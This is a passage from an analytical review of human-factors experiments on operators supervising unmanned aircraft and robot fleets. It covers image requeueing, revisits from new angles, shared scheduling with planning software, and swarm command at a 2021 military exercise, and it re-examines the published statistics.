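- **No requeue.** Participants had to mark a location before they could leave an image.
- **Suggested requeue.** Participants could requeue at any time, and a flashing message suggested it after 25 seconds.
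- **Forced requeue.** Participants could requeue at any time, and the software did it for them after 25 seconds.

A requeued target became available again after 15 seconds, marked with an orange circle to show that the participant had already visited it. Participants then had to send an aircraft back, but the simulator showed them the same picture. Showing some participants a timer during their searches made no significant difference.

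Bertuccelli and Cummings left out three participants whose share of targets found was far from the average. The others produced these results:

| | No requeue | Suggested requeue | Forced requeue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average search time | 21.8 s | 19.8 s | 18.9 s |
| Share of all targets found | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| Utilization | 43% | 46% | 46% |

Both requeue modes improved accuracy and search time by a statistically significant amount over the mode without requeueing. The two did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy. Participants were also slightly more confident with suggested requeueing than with none (3.95 versus 3.79 out of 5).

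The shorter search times do not necessarily mean that people found targets faster, because giving up on a hard image after 25 seconds also lowers the average.

The share of targets found fell from 54 to 51 percent with requeueing, or about one target in a session with 40. The drop was not significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a loss that small, so requeueing may still have reduced the number of targets found.

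### Why were answers on later looks worse?

Participants answered wrongly 22.7 percent of the time on the first look, 41.5 percent on the second and 63.2 percent on the third. Only the rise from the first look to the second was statistically significant. The error rate on the last look was 85.7 percent, but participants opened only 19 images a fourth or fifth time.

One possible cause is that people answer the easy images at once, so the images that come back are mostly hard. Bertuccelli and Cummings emphasize other causes. They suggest that participants learned nothing new from seeing the same picture again, and that they felt pressure to answer and sometimes accepted a mistake to avoid another search.

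If the second look at an image is as informative as the first, the chance of an error on that image should stay the same, so a lack of new information cannot by itself explain the rise in errors. The returning images must be harder, or people must search them less well, for example because they are in a hurry.

The published averages make it possible to estimate how much harder the returning images were:

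| First looks, per session | No requeue | Suggested requeue | Forced requeue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images opened | 32.6 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| Images answered | 32.6 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| Wrong answers | 27.8% | 19.2% | 19.1% |

Together, these error rates give exactly the 22.7 percent reported for first looks, so that figure includes the sessions in which participants had to answer everything. When participants could requeue, their error rate on the first look was only 19 percent, which makes the contrast with the second look greater than it seems.

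Suppose the images were equally hard in all three modes. Participants who had to answer all 100 images would get about 28 wrong. Participants who could requeue answered 77 of the 100 and got about 15 wrong. If they had answered the other 23 immediately, they would have got about 13 of those wrong, an error rate of about 57 percent.

The actual error rate on second looks was lower, at 41.5 percent. The difficulty of the returning images is therefore enough to explain the whole rise, and there is no sign that looking again made people worse. But this does not prove that looking again helped, because the images participants answered on the second look were probably easier than the full set they had requeued on the first. Participants reopened only 311 of those roughly 524 images, and they could put off the hardest ones again.

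Because each participant worked both with and without the option to put images off, the experiment can show that people put off hard ones, but not whether a second look at the same picture adds information or whether people hurried. Testing those questions would require software that brings back images chosen at random, including some that participants had already answered.

*Errors in visual search* describes an experiment that tested this with simple displays. Twenty students looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. If people miss 10 percent of the targets each time by chance, they should miss the same target twice in only 1 percent of displays. If certain targets are impossible for them to find, they should miss the same 10 percent both times. The results were very close to the prediction for chance, so people who missed a target usually found it when they looked at an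 identical display again.

A second look at the same picture can therefore help, at least when the target is clearly visible. This may not hold for a target that is hard to see, such as a helicopter pad that blends into a roof. The students also gave an answer every time, whereas an operator who requeues an image has already searched it without finding the target.

### What the other figures show

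People who requeued more found fewer targets, with a strong correlation of −0.71. Bertuccelli and Cummings interpret this as evidence that requeueing lowered performance. However, in the forced mode the software requeued any search that lasted 25 seconds, so slow searchers had more requeues, and they would probably have found fewer targets anyway. Comparing the modes is a better way to measure the effect of requeueing, and it shows a drop of one to three percentage points.

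In the suggested mode, 149 of the 269 requeues came after the message suggesting a requeue appeared. The paper also describes this 55.3 percent share of requeues as the share of participants who ignored the suggestion and kept searching. But some of those participants may have been following the suggestion, and the figure excludes anyone who ignored it and marked a location.

To measure how often people followed the advice, researchers would need to know how many searches lasted 25 seconds. In the forced mode, 274 did. If the number was similar in the suggested mode, participants requeued after about half of the messages.

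Bertuccelli and Cummings also say that the experiment validates their model, because the predicted and measured shares of targets found did not differ significantly:

| | Model | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No requeue | 58% | 54% |
| Suggested requeue | 53% | 53% |
| Forced requeue | 55% | 51% |

The lack of a significant difference is only weak support for the model. With 33 people and this much variation between them, each measured average is uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction. A model that predicted 54 percent for every mode would have passed the same test. The exact match for suggested requeueing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took the share of searches that people requeue from the same experiment. They put it at 38 percent, although the published counts suggest about a quarter at most.

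The model correctly predicted the direction of the results, which were higher accuracy and slightly fewer targets found. But errors rose sharply on later looks, which contradicts the model's apparent assumption that a returning image is no harder than a new one. A better model would give each image a lasting level of difficulty.

### Should operators skip hard images for good?

Bertuccelli and Cummings suggest that letting operators skip an image without returning to it may work better. This depends on what else the operator could do with the time. By the published counts, participants took 402 relooks in the two modes with requeueing, or between five and six per session. They answered on about 230 of these, and probably a little more than half the answers were right. Participants therefore found one or two targets per session by relooking.

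The relooks took about 17 seconds each, or roughly a minute and a half per session. If new images were waiting, an operator could search four or five of them in that time and find three or four targets. Relooks are therefore a poor use of time when there is a backlog, but they can add targets when the operator would otherwise be idle. Operators might do better to follow the standard retrial queue's rule of turning to the pool only when nothing else is waiting, although people do not behave this way. An aircraft would still have to fly back, so the rule would also have to account for whether one was free.

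The operator could also pass a skipped image to a teammate. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs searching laboratory versions of mammograms missed fewer targets than people working alone. Both members of each pair searched, whereas a teammate who received only the skipped images would get the hardest ones, so the benefit could be smaller. The extra person would also have to be paid.

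### Looking from a new angle

In the simulator, an aircraft that returned to a target brought back the same picture, but a real aircraft could return at a different height or from the other side. *Operator Aided Decision Processes for UAVs in a Stochastic Environment* (Baker, Girard and colleagues, 2008) models the decision to send an aircraft back by separating two reasons for a mistake. The target's identifying feature may be out of view, or the operator may misjudge it when it is visible.

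Suppose the feature is visible from 60 percent of angles, and an operator who can see it recognises it 90 percent of the time. The first look has a 54 percent chance of success (0.6 × 0.9). If it fails, the feature was probably hidden, so a second look from the same angle has only a 12 percent chance of success, compared with 54 percent from an unrelated angle. Over both looks, the operator finds 59 percent of targets with the same view and 79 percent with a new one.

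Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, report a test of revisits with better views. Each participant watched video from four simulated aircraft passing white vans. The targets were vans marked on the side with a Y rather than a V. Each letter was visible for only 2.2 to 4.6 seconds, and the viewing angle and image resolution varied.

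After the participant answered, software decided whether an aircraft should return and which view would be best. It used a record of how often this participant had made mistakes under 16 combinations of conditions. In each run, the aircraft passed 20 vans and revisited 12 of them.

On first looks, the participant mistook 35 percent of the non-target vans for targets and missed 17 percent of the targets, according to *Improving Target Acquisition Performance by Integrating Human Behavior Models* (Naderer, Patzek and colleagues, 2015). With revisits, these rates were 5 and 12 percent, according to *Optimal Human-Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (Kalyanam, Pachter and colleagues, 2016), which appears to describe the same experiment. Half the vans were targets, so the share of correct answers rose from 74 to about 91 percent.

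Second looks were consistently very accurate, unlike in the requeueing experiment. This fits the idea that a better view supplies the missing information. But the participant had seen each van for only a few seconds, so another pass with the same view might also have helped. The experiment did not test this.

The main result comes from one person, a member of the research team. Two other team members also improved when the software used the first participant's error record, but all three knew the purpose of the study. The improvement also required 12 revisits for every 20 vans, or 60 percent more passes. In a mission where new targets keep appearing, those extra passes would delay the first look at other places.

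A planner therefore has to weigh the benefit of a better second view against the time it takes. *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (2023) includes this trade-off in a route-planning model, in which the operator's chance of classifying a target correctly depends on how long a vehicle stays at the target and how much time passes between visits.

None of these experiments used a different type of sensor for the second look. A thermal camera might reveal a person or a warm engine that an ordinary camera misses in the dark, but it may not help an operator find a painted helicopter pad. An experiment could measure the benefit by giving people a second look at each scene with the old view, a new angle or a new sensor, chosen at random.

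## Should the operator or the software set the schedule?

In experiments on shared scheduling, operators helped most by telling the software where to search. They added no measurable benefit when following targets the vehicles had already found. Overall results did not improve when software dictated the order of the operator's own work.

There are four main ways to divide the decision:

| Arrangement | What happens when a new target appears and every vehicle is busy |
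|---|---|
| Operator alone | The operator decides which vehicle goes and what it leaves undone |
| Software proposes | The software offers a new schedule, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Operator sets the goals | The operator tells the software what matters most, and it works out the schedule |
| Software decides | The software sends a vehicle without asking |

### Advice about one aircraft or all four

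In the MAUVE experiment, overloaded operators did worse with scheduling advice than with a plain timeline. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007) redesigned the advice and tested it on 15 people, who supervised four aircraft in the same strike mission (*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*).

The new display, called StarVis, put a small diagram beside each aircraft's timeline. A plain rectangle meant the software predicted no problems in the next 15 minutes. Triangles on its left side stood for targets the aircraft would reach too late, and triangles on its right stood for conflicts, in which two or more aircraft would need the operator at once. Operators could also tick a box beside a target to see what would happen if they asked for a later deadline and got it.

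One group had only the timeline. A second had a local version, in which ticking a box changed one aircraft's diagram. The third had a "quasi-global" version, in which ticking a box could change the diagrams of all four.

The local group scored significantly higher than both of the others, in both calm and busy sessions. The quasi-global group did no better than people without any diagram, although its wider view should have helped, because delaying one target can create a conflict with another aircraft.

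Suppose an operator considers delaying a medium-priority target. In the local version, one diagram shows that the delay would make the aircraft late for a high-priority target, so the operator drops the idea. In the quasi-global version, the operator has to compare present and predicted problems across four diagrams to reach the same decision. People using that version switched boxes on and off about 18 times on average, compared with nine in the local group. Cummings and colleagues conclude that the local version gave people just enough information for a good decision under time pressure.

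*Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010), which appears to describe the same experiment, explains that the local version also let people compare alternatives side by side, whereas the quasi-global version merged the effects of every ticked box. The local group's advantage may therefore come from easier comparison as well as from a narrower view. Neither version recommended a complete schedule, so the experiment does not show how people would perform with software that calculated and proposed the best overall plan.

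The best participants concentrated on late arrivals, which meant a certain miss, and worried less about conflicts, which might cause no harm. People who asked for more delays scored lower, partly because the score deducted points for excessive requests. The local group still scored higher after Cummings and Brzezinski adjusted for the number of requests.

Although these results suggest that showing only late arrivals would be enough, people in a follow-up experiment did better with the local StarVis than with a simple bar chart of late arrivals. Information about conflicts apparently helped as long as it did not dominate the display.

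### Vehicles that divide the work among themselves

Software can take over more of the schedule by deciding which vehicle does which task. Cummings, How and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, tested this in a mission to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The team consisted of a helicopter-like aircraft, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. They shared out tasks by auction:

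1. Each vehicle calculates how much a task would add to the score of its own plan and bids that amount.
2. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder gets the task.
3. The vehicles repeat both steps until no two of them claim the same task.

If a new target would add six points to the boat's plan and nine to the fixed-wing aircraft's, the aircraft gets the target and the boat bids on another task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction took less than a second.

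The operator identified targets, set their priority and approved weapon launches. The operator could also mark areas for one of the vehicles to search, but could not send a particular vehicle anywhere. When the software had a better plan, a button flashed. The operator could then accept the new plan, drag another task into it to see whether the task would fit, or keep the old plan.

Operators could correct a weakness in the planner by spotting and marking promising areas that it left unexplored. A vehicle with time to spare searched wherever it was most likely to find something, but the planner looked only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The vehicle could therefore keep searching nearby ground while a more promising area on the far side of the map remained unexplored.

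In the experiment, 31 people each did three ten-minute sessions, in which the software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, another person played a "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every plan and added no search areas unprompted.

| Task | Operators who worked with the planner, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
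| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Destroying hostile targets | No difference |

There is no sign that these operators worsened performance on any of the four tasks. They could add little to tracking, because the planner already tracked targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. To destroy a target, the armed aircraft only had to follow it until the operator approved the launch.

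The difference in area searched disappeared at the 120-second interval because the obedient operator's results improved. Vehicles searched between tasks, and they had more time to do so when the software released new tasks less often. Some of the human advantage at short intervals therefore came from how often the experiment made the system replan. But operators who worked with the planner still found more targets at 120 seconds, so they probably chose better places and times to search.

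The 50 percent figure comes from only the nine of 31 participants who considered new plans when prompted, as instructed. The comparison left out the other 22, who had performed significantly worse. The figure shows what good, cooperative operators can add, but not whether an average operator would improve on the software. Cummings and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart), as evidence that operators who refuse to work with the planner can lower the system's performance and increase their own workload.

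Unlike the obedient operator, the nine changed about 30 percent of the proposed plans and could add their own search areas. Testing an obedient operator who accepted every plan but also added search areas would have shown which difference mattered more.

### Changing the planner's goals

A planner compares schedules using an objective function, a formula that gives each goal a weight. If the weights no longer match the commander's priorities, the operator has to correct one plan after another. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) let operators change the weights instead.

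They used the same simulator with five goals: covering new ground, searching areas the operator had marked, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Each goal had a weight of 1 when switched on and 0.05 when switched off, except destroying targets, whose weight fell to zero.

Suppose one plan would track 80 percent of the known targets and cover 20 percent of the unexplored area, and another would do the reverse. If the planner adds up the weighted goals and only the tracking goal is on, the first plan scores 0.81 and the second 0.24. If only the coverage goal is on, the scores swap.

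Thirty people took part. One group had fixed goals, another could switch on one goal at a time, and a third could choose any combination. Each person did two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. Both groups that could change the goals were better at updating a target's status when new intelligence arrived. People who could combine goals rated their performance and confidence highest.

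The group limited to one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put finding targets first. But its ten members changed goals about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times in the group that could combine goals, and three of them destroyed a target when their orders forbade it. Nobody in the other groups did this. Clare and colleagues think the frequent switching increased the risk of error. This is plausible but uncertain, because chance alone would put all three errors in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

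Across all groups, participants found 11 percent more targets in the mission with changing orders. The new orders may have reminded them of their goals. A simpler explanation is that this mission began with an order to look for new targets, whereas participants in the other mission had orders to track and destroy the targets they found.

### When robots ask for help

Software can also schedule the operator's own work. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with simulated robots that followed set routes through a building and sometimes failed. The operator's main job was to find and mark victims, and the second was to rescue failed robots by driving them to their next waypoint.

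In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots with no alerts, with a list of every failed robot, or with alerts that appeared one at a time in the order the robots failed. Every failure was equally hard to fix, so the order of repair should not have mattered. With the full list, failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds per session for the operator to select them, compared with 1,120 seconds with single alerts and 1,210 with none. Only the difference between the full list and no alerts was clearly significant. People found about as many victims in all three conditions.

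The second experiment had 30 participants, eight robots and four kinds of failure. Some failures took longer to fix than others, so the experiment could test a rule called shortest job first. Suppose three robots need 20, 40 and 90 seconds of help. If the operator works from shortest to longest, the robots are running again after 20, 60 and 150 seconds. If the operator works from longest to shortest, the times are 90, 130 and 150 seconds. The total work is the same, but robots are back an average of 47 seconds sooner when the shortest job goes first.

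| Average per session | Full list | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance covered | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |

Again, the number of victims found did not differ. People with the full list missed more of the victims who appeared on camera, perhaps because choosing robots distracted them from the video. Their robots may also have passed more victims, since they seem to have traveled farther, although the difference in distance was not significant.

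The researchers have interpreted the second experiment in two ways. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, concluded that software can schedule attention effectively, because shortest job first was close to the best condition on every measure except missed victims. In 2014, Lewis and colleagues stressed that shortest job first should have beaten the operators' own choices and did not, though they still called the approach promising. Both readings fit the data, because the imposed order did little harm but did not show its theoretical advantage.

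As in the maze study, people may have needed extra time for robots they had not chosen, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the second experiment, people with the full list were quickest to mark a victim after selecting a robot, which suggests that they knew the robot's situation better. In the first experiment, however, people with the full list took 17.6 seconds, while those without alerts took 14.9.

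These alerts were always correct. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared alerts that were 90 percent reliable with ones that were 50 percent reliable, using either a full-list queue or a shortest-job-first queue. The two queues worked equally well. With the more reliable alerts, operators fixed a larger share of the failures and responded faster, but reported a higher workload.

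The reliable system gave more alerts, which probably explains the extra workload and suggests that the unreliable system left failures unreported. A designer who looked only at workload might prefer the unreliable system, even though more of its robots would be standing still without the operator knowing.

### When aircraft drop out

A schedule that worked at the start of a mission may fail when a vehicle is lost. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues studied this with 40 people in pairs. Each pair shared six simulated aircraft in a search after a disaster. One partner planned while the other watched the cameras. In half the sessions, three of the aircraft dropped out.

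The planner either assigned every aircraft by hand or started from the software's assignments and changed them where necessary. If the software had sent aircraft A, B and C to places X, Y and Z, the planner could send A to Y instead. The software then kept A there and divided X and Z between B and C.

With the software, planners made about five assignments by hand per session instead of 26, but the pairs did not find more targets. When aircraft dropped out, pairs with the software completed an average of 5.9 tasks, compared with 2.6 for pairs without it. The results varied widely, and this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

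The software's effect on workload depended on whether aircraft dropped out. When none did, planners rated their workload at 35 with the software and 29 without it. When some did, the ratings were 30 with it and 31 without it. It seems that checking the software's plans added work, but that the software saved about as much work as it added when the team had to replan.

A single operator would also have to watch the cameras, and so would gain more from having fewer assignments to make but have less time to notice a bad assignment.

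### Do people add knowledge or get in the way?

The case for human involvement is strongest when people have information the planner lacks. In the search and tracking mission, they could spot neglected areas beyond the planner's four-waypoint horizon. Ramchurn's participants noticed that the software did not account for their search priorities or avoid places they had already explored.

People are also good at some spatial problems. *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, by Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues, cites research in which people connected 10 to 20 cities by routes within 1 percent of the shortest length. In the paper's own experiment, 16 people planned missions of 10 to 32 tasks for two to four underwater vehicles. The best results came when a person drew up a few plans and software improved them.

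The software used a genetic algorithm, which could get stuck on a mediocre plan when it started from random ones. A human plan gave it a better starting point. The participants had four to ten minutes per mission, and after each attempt they learned how far their plan was from the best one the software had found in two hours. An operator in a real mission would not have that feedback and might have only seconds to decide.

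The evidence that operators hurt performance comes mainly from situations where they had too little time or too much to consider. Overloaded operators in MAUVE tried to solve distant problems while aircraft needed immediate help. People with the quasi-global display spent time comparing consequences and gained nothing. These results support limiting what the operator has to decide during busy periods, but they do not show that people plan poorly when they have time.

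Some apparent interference may also reflect goals that the score doesn't measure. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions in advance. The plans scored best on target value and mission time when people could not adjust the planner's weights. Participants said afterwards they had also considered other factors, such as risk. A commander who cared about losing aircraft might have preferred their plans.

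Correcting a person's poor choices doesn't necessarily improve results. In the maze study by Crandall and colleagues, imposing a computed order did not raise scores, partly because people took longer over each robot. They were about a second faster per robot when they saw recommendations but could ignore them. Recommendations therefore seem to take up less of the operator's time than imposed choices, but they didn't raise scores either.

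A better planner that could look 20 waypoints ahead might find the neglected areas itself, which would remove part of the advantage people had in 2012. Someone would still need to tell it about a changed priority or a report from the ground.

A language model can make it easier to pass on such information. The 2026 system by Sautenkov and colleagues, for example, plans routes from a one-sentence description of the mission. An operator who looked at the plan might catch routes that miss the incident, but might also make good ones worse. The tests involved no operators, so they could not show which is more likely.

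### Too much trust and too little

Cooperative operators found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator, who accepted every plan. The obedient operator was following instructions, so the comparison shows how much over-reliance can reduce the number of targets found, but not how common it is. In MAUVE, people with the most automated version may have relied on it too much when they failed to stop attacks on cancelled targets.

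Distrust was more visible in the later experiments. Most of the 31 participants in the search and tracking mission ignored the planner's prompts at least some of the time. According to Cummings and colleagues, participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and none of the nine who cooperated had such experience. This matters because military personnel would use the system. However, Clare and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same simulator in which military experience made no difference to performance or workload.

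People may distrust a planner because they cannot see why it produced a given schedule. Some of Clare's participants saw vehicles that seemed idle while tasks remained unassigned, and concluded that the planner had made a mistake. One wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." They had little training in how the planner worked and probably did not know all the constraints it used. An explanation beside each unassigned task, such as "not enough fuel", might have prevented some of this distrust.

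In the maze study, nine of the 12 participants thought the recommendations were not ideal or not important. When participants were free to ignore the recommendations, they followed about 60 percent of them. When the recommendations were hidden, their choices still matched 50 percent of them. Seeing the recommendations therefore changed only about one choice in ten, although several participants said it drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed.

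Eight of the 12 preferred this version, and eight liked the imposed order least, even though they reported a lower workload with it. But in the second experiment on robots that asked for help, participants reported more frustration when they chose from the full list than with either imposed order.

Ramchurn's participants shared the scheduling with the software. They relied on it for routine assignments, but one monitored each new allocation, and some pairs sent two aircraft to an important area in case one dropped out. They knew the software might not handle such a failure as they wished.

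How often people override a planner does not show whether they trust it too much or too little. The nine cooperative operators changed about 30 percent of its plans, but whether that was too many or too few depends on how many of the plans were bad. To find out, researchers could mix plans with known flaws among good ones and count how many of each kind the operators changed.

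## Can one operator command a group instead of single vehicles?

One operator can command a group of vehicles with a single order if software assigns the tasks and keeps the vehicles out of each other's way. In a US field exercise in 2021, one person directed about 100 small robots, some of them simulated, in this way. But someone still has to check the images and deal with vehicles in trouble, and both jobs usually grow with the size of the fleet.

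### How command effort grows

Swarm robotics researchers often aim for "scale invariance", which *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes as managing a swarm effectively whatever its size. Whether that is possible depends on how the operator gives orders.

Suppose an order takes 20 seconds to give. If one order serves the whole group, the effort stays at 20 seconds however many vehicles there are. If each vehicle needs its own order, the effort grows in proportion to the fleet. It grows faster still if the operator also has to make sure that the vehicles don't collide or search the same street, because the number of pairs to compare rises roughly with the square of the number of vehicles. At five seconds per pair, the totals are:

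| Vehicles | One order for the group | One order each | One order each, every pair checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 s | 80 s | 110 s |
| 10 | 20 s | 3.3 min | 7.1 min |
| 20 | 20 s | 6.7 min | 22.5 min |
| 100 | 20 s | 33 min | 7.4 h |

A sensible operator would compare only vehicles near each other, so the actual effort would grow more slowly than in the last column. Even so, nobody could coordinate 100 vehicles by hand.

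Giving orders is only part of the job, though. Suppose that every ten minutes the operator sends the vehicles to new places, each vehicle brings back one image that takes 25 seconds to search, and one vehicle in 20 has a problem that takes a minute to fix. With separate orders, each vehicle takes 48 seconds of the operator's time every ten minutes, so the operator can handle at most 12 vehicles. A single group order raises the limit only to 20, because each vehicle still needs 28 seconds for its image and its share of the problems.

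If each vehicle still needed its own order, software that removed four-fifths of the images would also raise the limit, to 21 vehicles. With both the software and group command, the limit would be 72. Group command therefore helps a search mission most when there are also fewer images, but an unreliable detector would limit the gain.

### How one order reaches many vehicles

An operator can command a group by specifying where to search and letting the vehicles divide the area among themselves. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the operator marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the vehicles move so that the time the swarm spends in each area comes to match the operator's priorities. If half the priority lies on one street, the vehicles together spend about half their time there. They coordinate by exchanging messages, and in the worst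 case the swarm should still do as well as a single vehicle. The researchers expected this to spare the operator from managing each vehicle, but had not yet measured its effect on mental load.

Another way is to prepare the group's actions in advance. The roboticist Julie Adams told Oregon State University that a swarm commander can pick a "play" and make small adjustments to it, as a quarterback does in American football. She was describing OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency.

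### One hundred robots in a training town

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's commanders at the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The robots were small wheeled vehicles and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots in it. A typical mission went like this:

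1. Before the mission, the team prepared a plan made up of tasks such as examining the outside of a building.
2. The commander started a whole set of these tasks with one action.
3. Software could assign robots that were close by and had the right cameras, and each robot found its own way there.
4. Drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low or their task was finished.
5. When the robots discovered something, the commander ordered new tasks or started the next part of the plan.

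Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes, but how far the evidence supports this depends on whether one counts simulated robots. On 16 November, one commander had 91 physical robots and sent out 74 of them at least once in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different robots. They were probably never all active at once, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and many robots went out several times. The next day, one commander had more than 100 robots on tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

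Two commanders shared the largest fleet, which had 140 physical and 50 simulated robots, and deployed 110 different robots between them. One felt that sharing the job lowered their workload, but the other felt busier because they had to talk more and work out who had caused what near the boundary between their areas. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes another system from the same programme, which aimed at more than 150 vehicles per operator.

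The exercise shows that one person can give orders to a fleet of about 100 robots, but it does not clearly show one person supervising 100 physical robots operating at once.

### How often was the commander overloaded?

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A noise meter stood on the table. Every five seconds, software used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) counted as overload and none as underload.

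Some periods were harder than average. On 16 November, distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. In those 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the shift. Adams and colleagues think some of the difference came from the stress of being watched, because stress raises the heart rate and therefore the estimate.

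The researchers also could not measure visual workload, which is important in search missions, because an eye tracker did not fit with the headset. Instead, they used a fixed average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, so the visual part of the estimate could not rise if a commander was struggling to follow the display. The noise meter failed most of the time, and the researchers filled in random values around its average.

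The commanders' own ratings, collected about every ten minutes, were usually lower than the estimates. But ratings can miss the busiest moments. For example, one rating was due when the estimate was high, and it was never recorded because of distraction.

The number of robots was a poor guide to overload. When rain forced the team indoors on 11 November, the same commander ran two shifts with simulated robots only. Less than 1 percent of the estimates showed overload with 80 robots, compared with 9.5 percent with 26 robots. The longest overload of the exercise, just over four minutes, came while the team was restarting a faulty system with 30 simulated robots.

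### What still needed a person

The commanders found the work hardest when they had to choose individual robots. Early on, the software did not distinguish between physical and simulated robots when assigning tasks. One commander, told to launch only simulated drones, had to pick them out one by one instead of giving a single order to a group, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people in the launch area. This commander felt "red lined" whenever the automatic choice could not be trusted.

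Launching many robots at once also made them block each other's paths. They usually resolved this themselves, but if a robot stayed stuck, the commander could order it to move a little and plan a new route. A larger launch still takes only one action, but it is likely to produce more such cases.

The radio network caused worse problems. It required a line of sight between each robot and a base station, so robots regularly lost contact. On 17 November the network failed repeatedly for about an hour and a half, and each time it was restarted, all the robots had to be restarted too. A group order saves time when all goes well, but it can also expose dozens of vehicles to the same problem at once. Later on 17 November, the commander launched a large group but saw no position updates for several minutes. Some of the older drones began to fall from the sky, probably because of strong gusts, and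 the commander could not start calling them back until the updates returned.

At another point, the position data were at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander said. An operator with one aircraft has the same problem when a link fails, but an operator with 100 may then have to find out which are still working.

People other than the commander did much of the work on the ground. Some watched for danger in the field, some laid out the robots and changed batteries, and one ran the computer that passed on the commander's orders. When the game's rules put drones out of action, someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived them. A team member also told the commander which buildings to examine. Adams and colleagues name these roles but don't say how many people filled them. If ten people had helped with the 91 physical robots, there would have been about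 eight robots per person, counting the commander.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. They used its display for three to eight hours a week. It is unclear how well a soldier with a few days' training would do.

The most important limitation for search missions is that the commanders did not have to search images. The targets were printed codes, similar to QR codes, that the robots' software could read easily. Real targets would produce more misses and false alarms, which Adams and colleagues expect could raise the workload. They had tried live video at earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor, the network could carry little video, and robots inside buildings could not transmit at all. They report workload and the number of robots sent out, but not the share of targets found.

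### When the drones fly themselves but still need help

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what happens as a fleet grows. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that were photographing buildings. The pilots wore mixed-reality headsets that displayed a three-dimensional model of the city in the room around them. Each mission lasted seven minutes.

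The drones chose building surfaces and flew their routes without help. The pilots relaunched drones after charging, changed routes to improve coverage and took over when a drone lost its satellite position. Three times per mission, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots, for example, which drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
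| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points photographed per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points photographed in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The totals in the last row are the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones. The total kept rising up to 15 drones, but awareness of individual drones had already dropped at 10. Xu and colleagues put the practical range at 5 to 10 drones, which makes sense if safety comes first, though 15 would be better if only the number of photographs mattered.

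Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones because some had little left to photograph nearby, rather than because the pilots were overloaded. There were only 532 points to photograph, and the largest fleets covered about 90 percent of them. With six participants, all the averages are quite uncertain.

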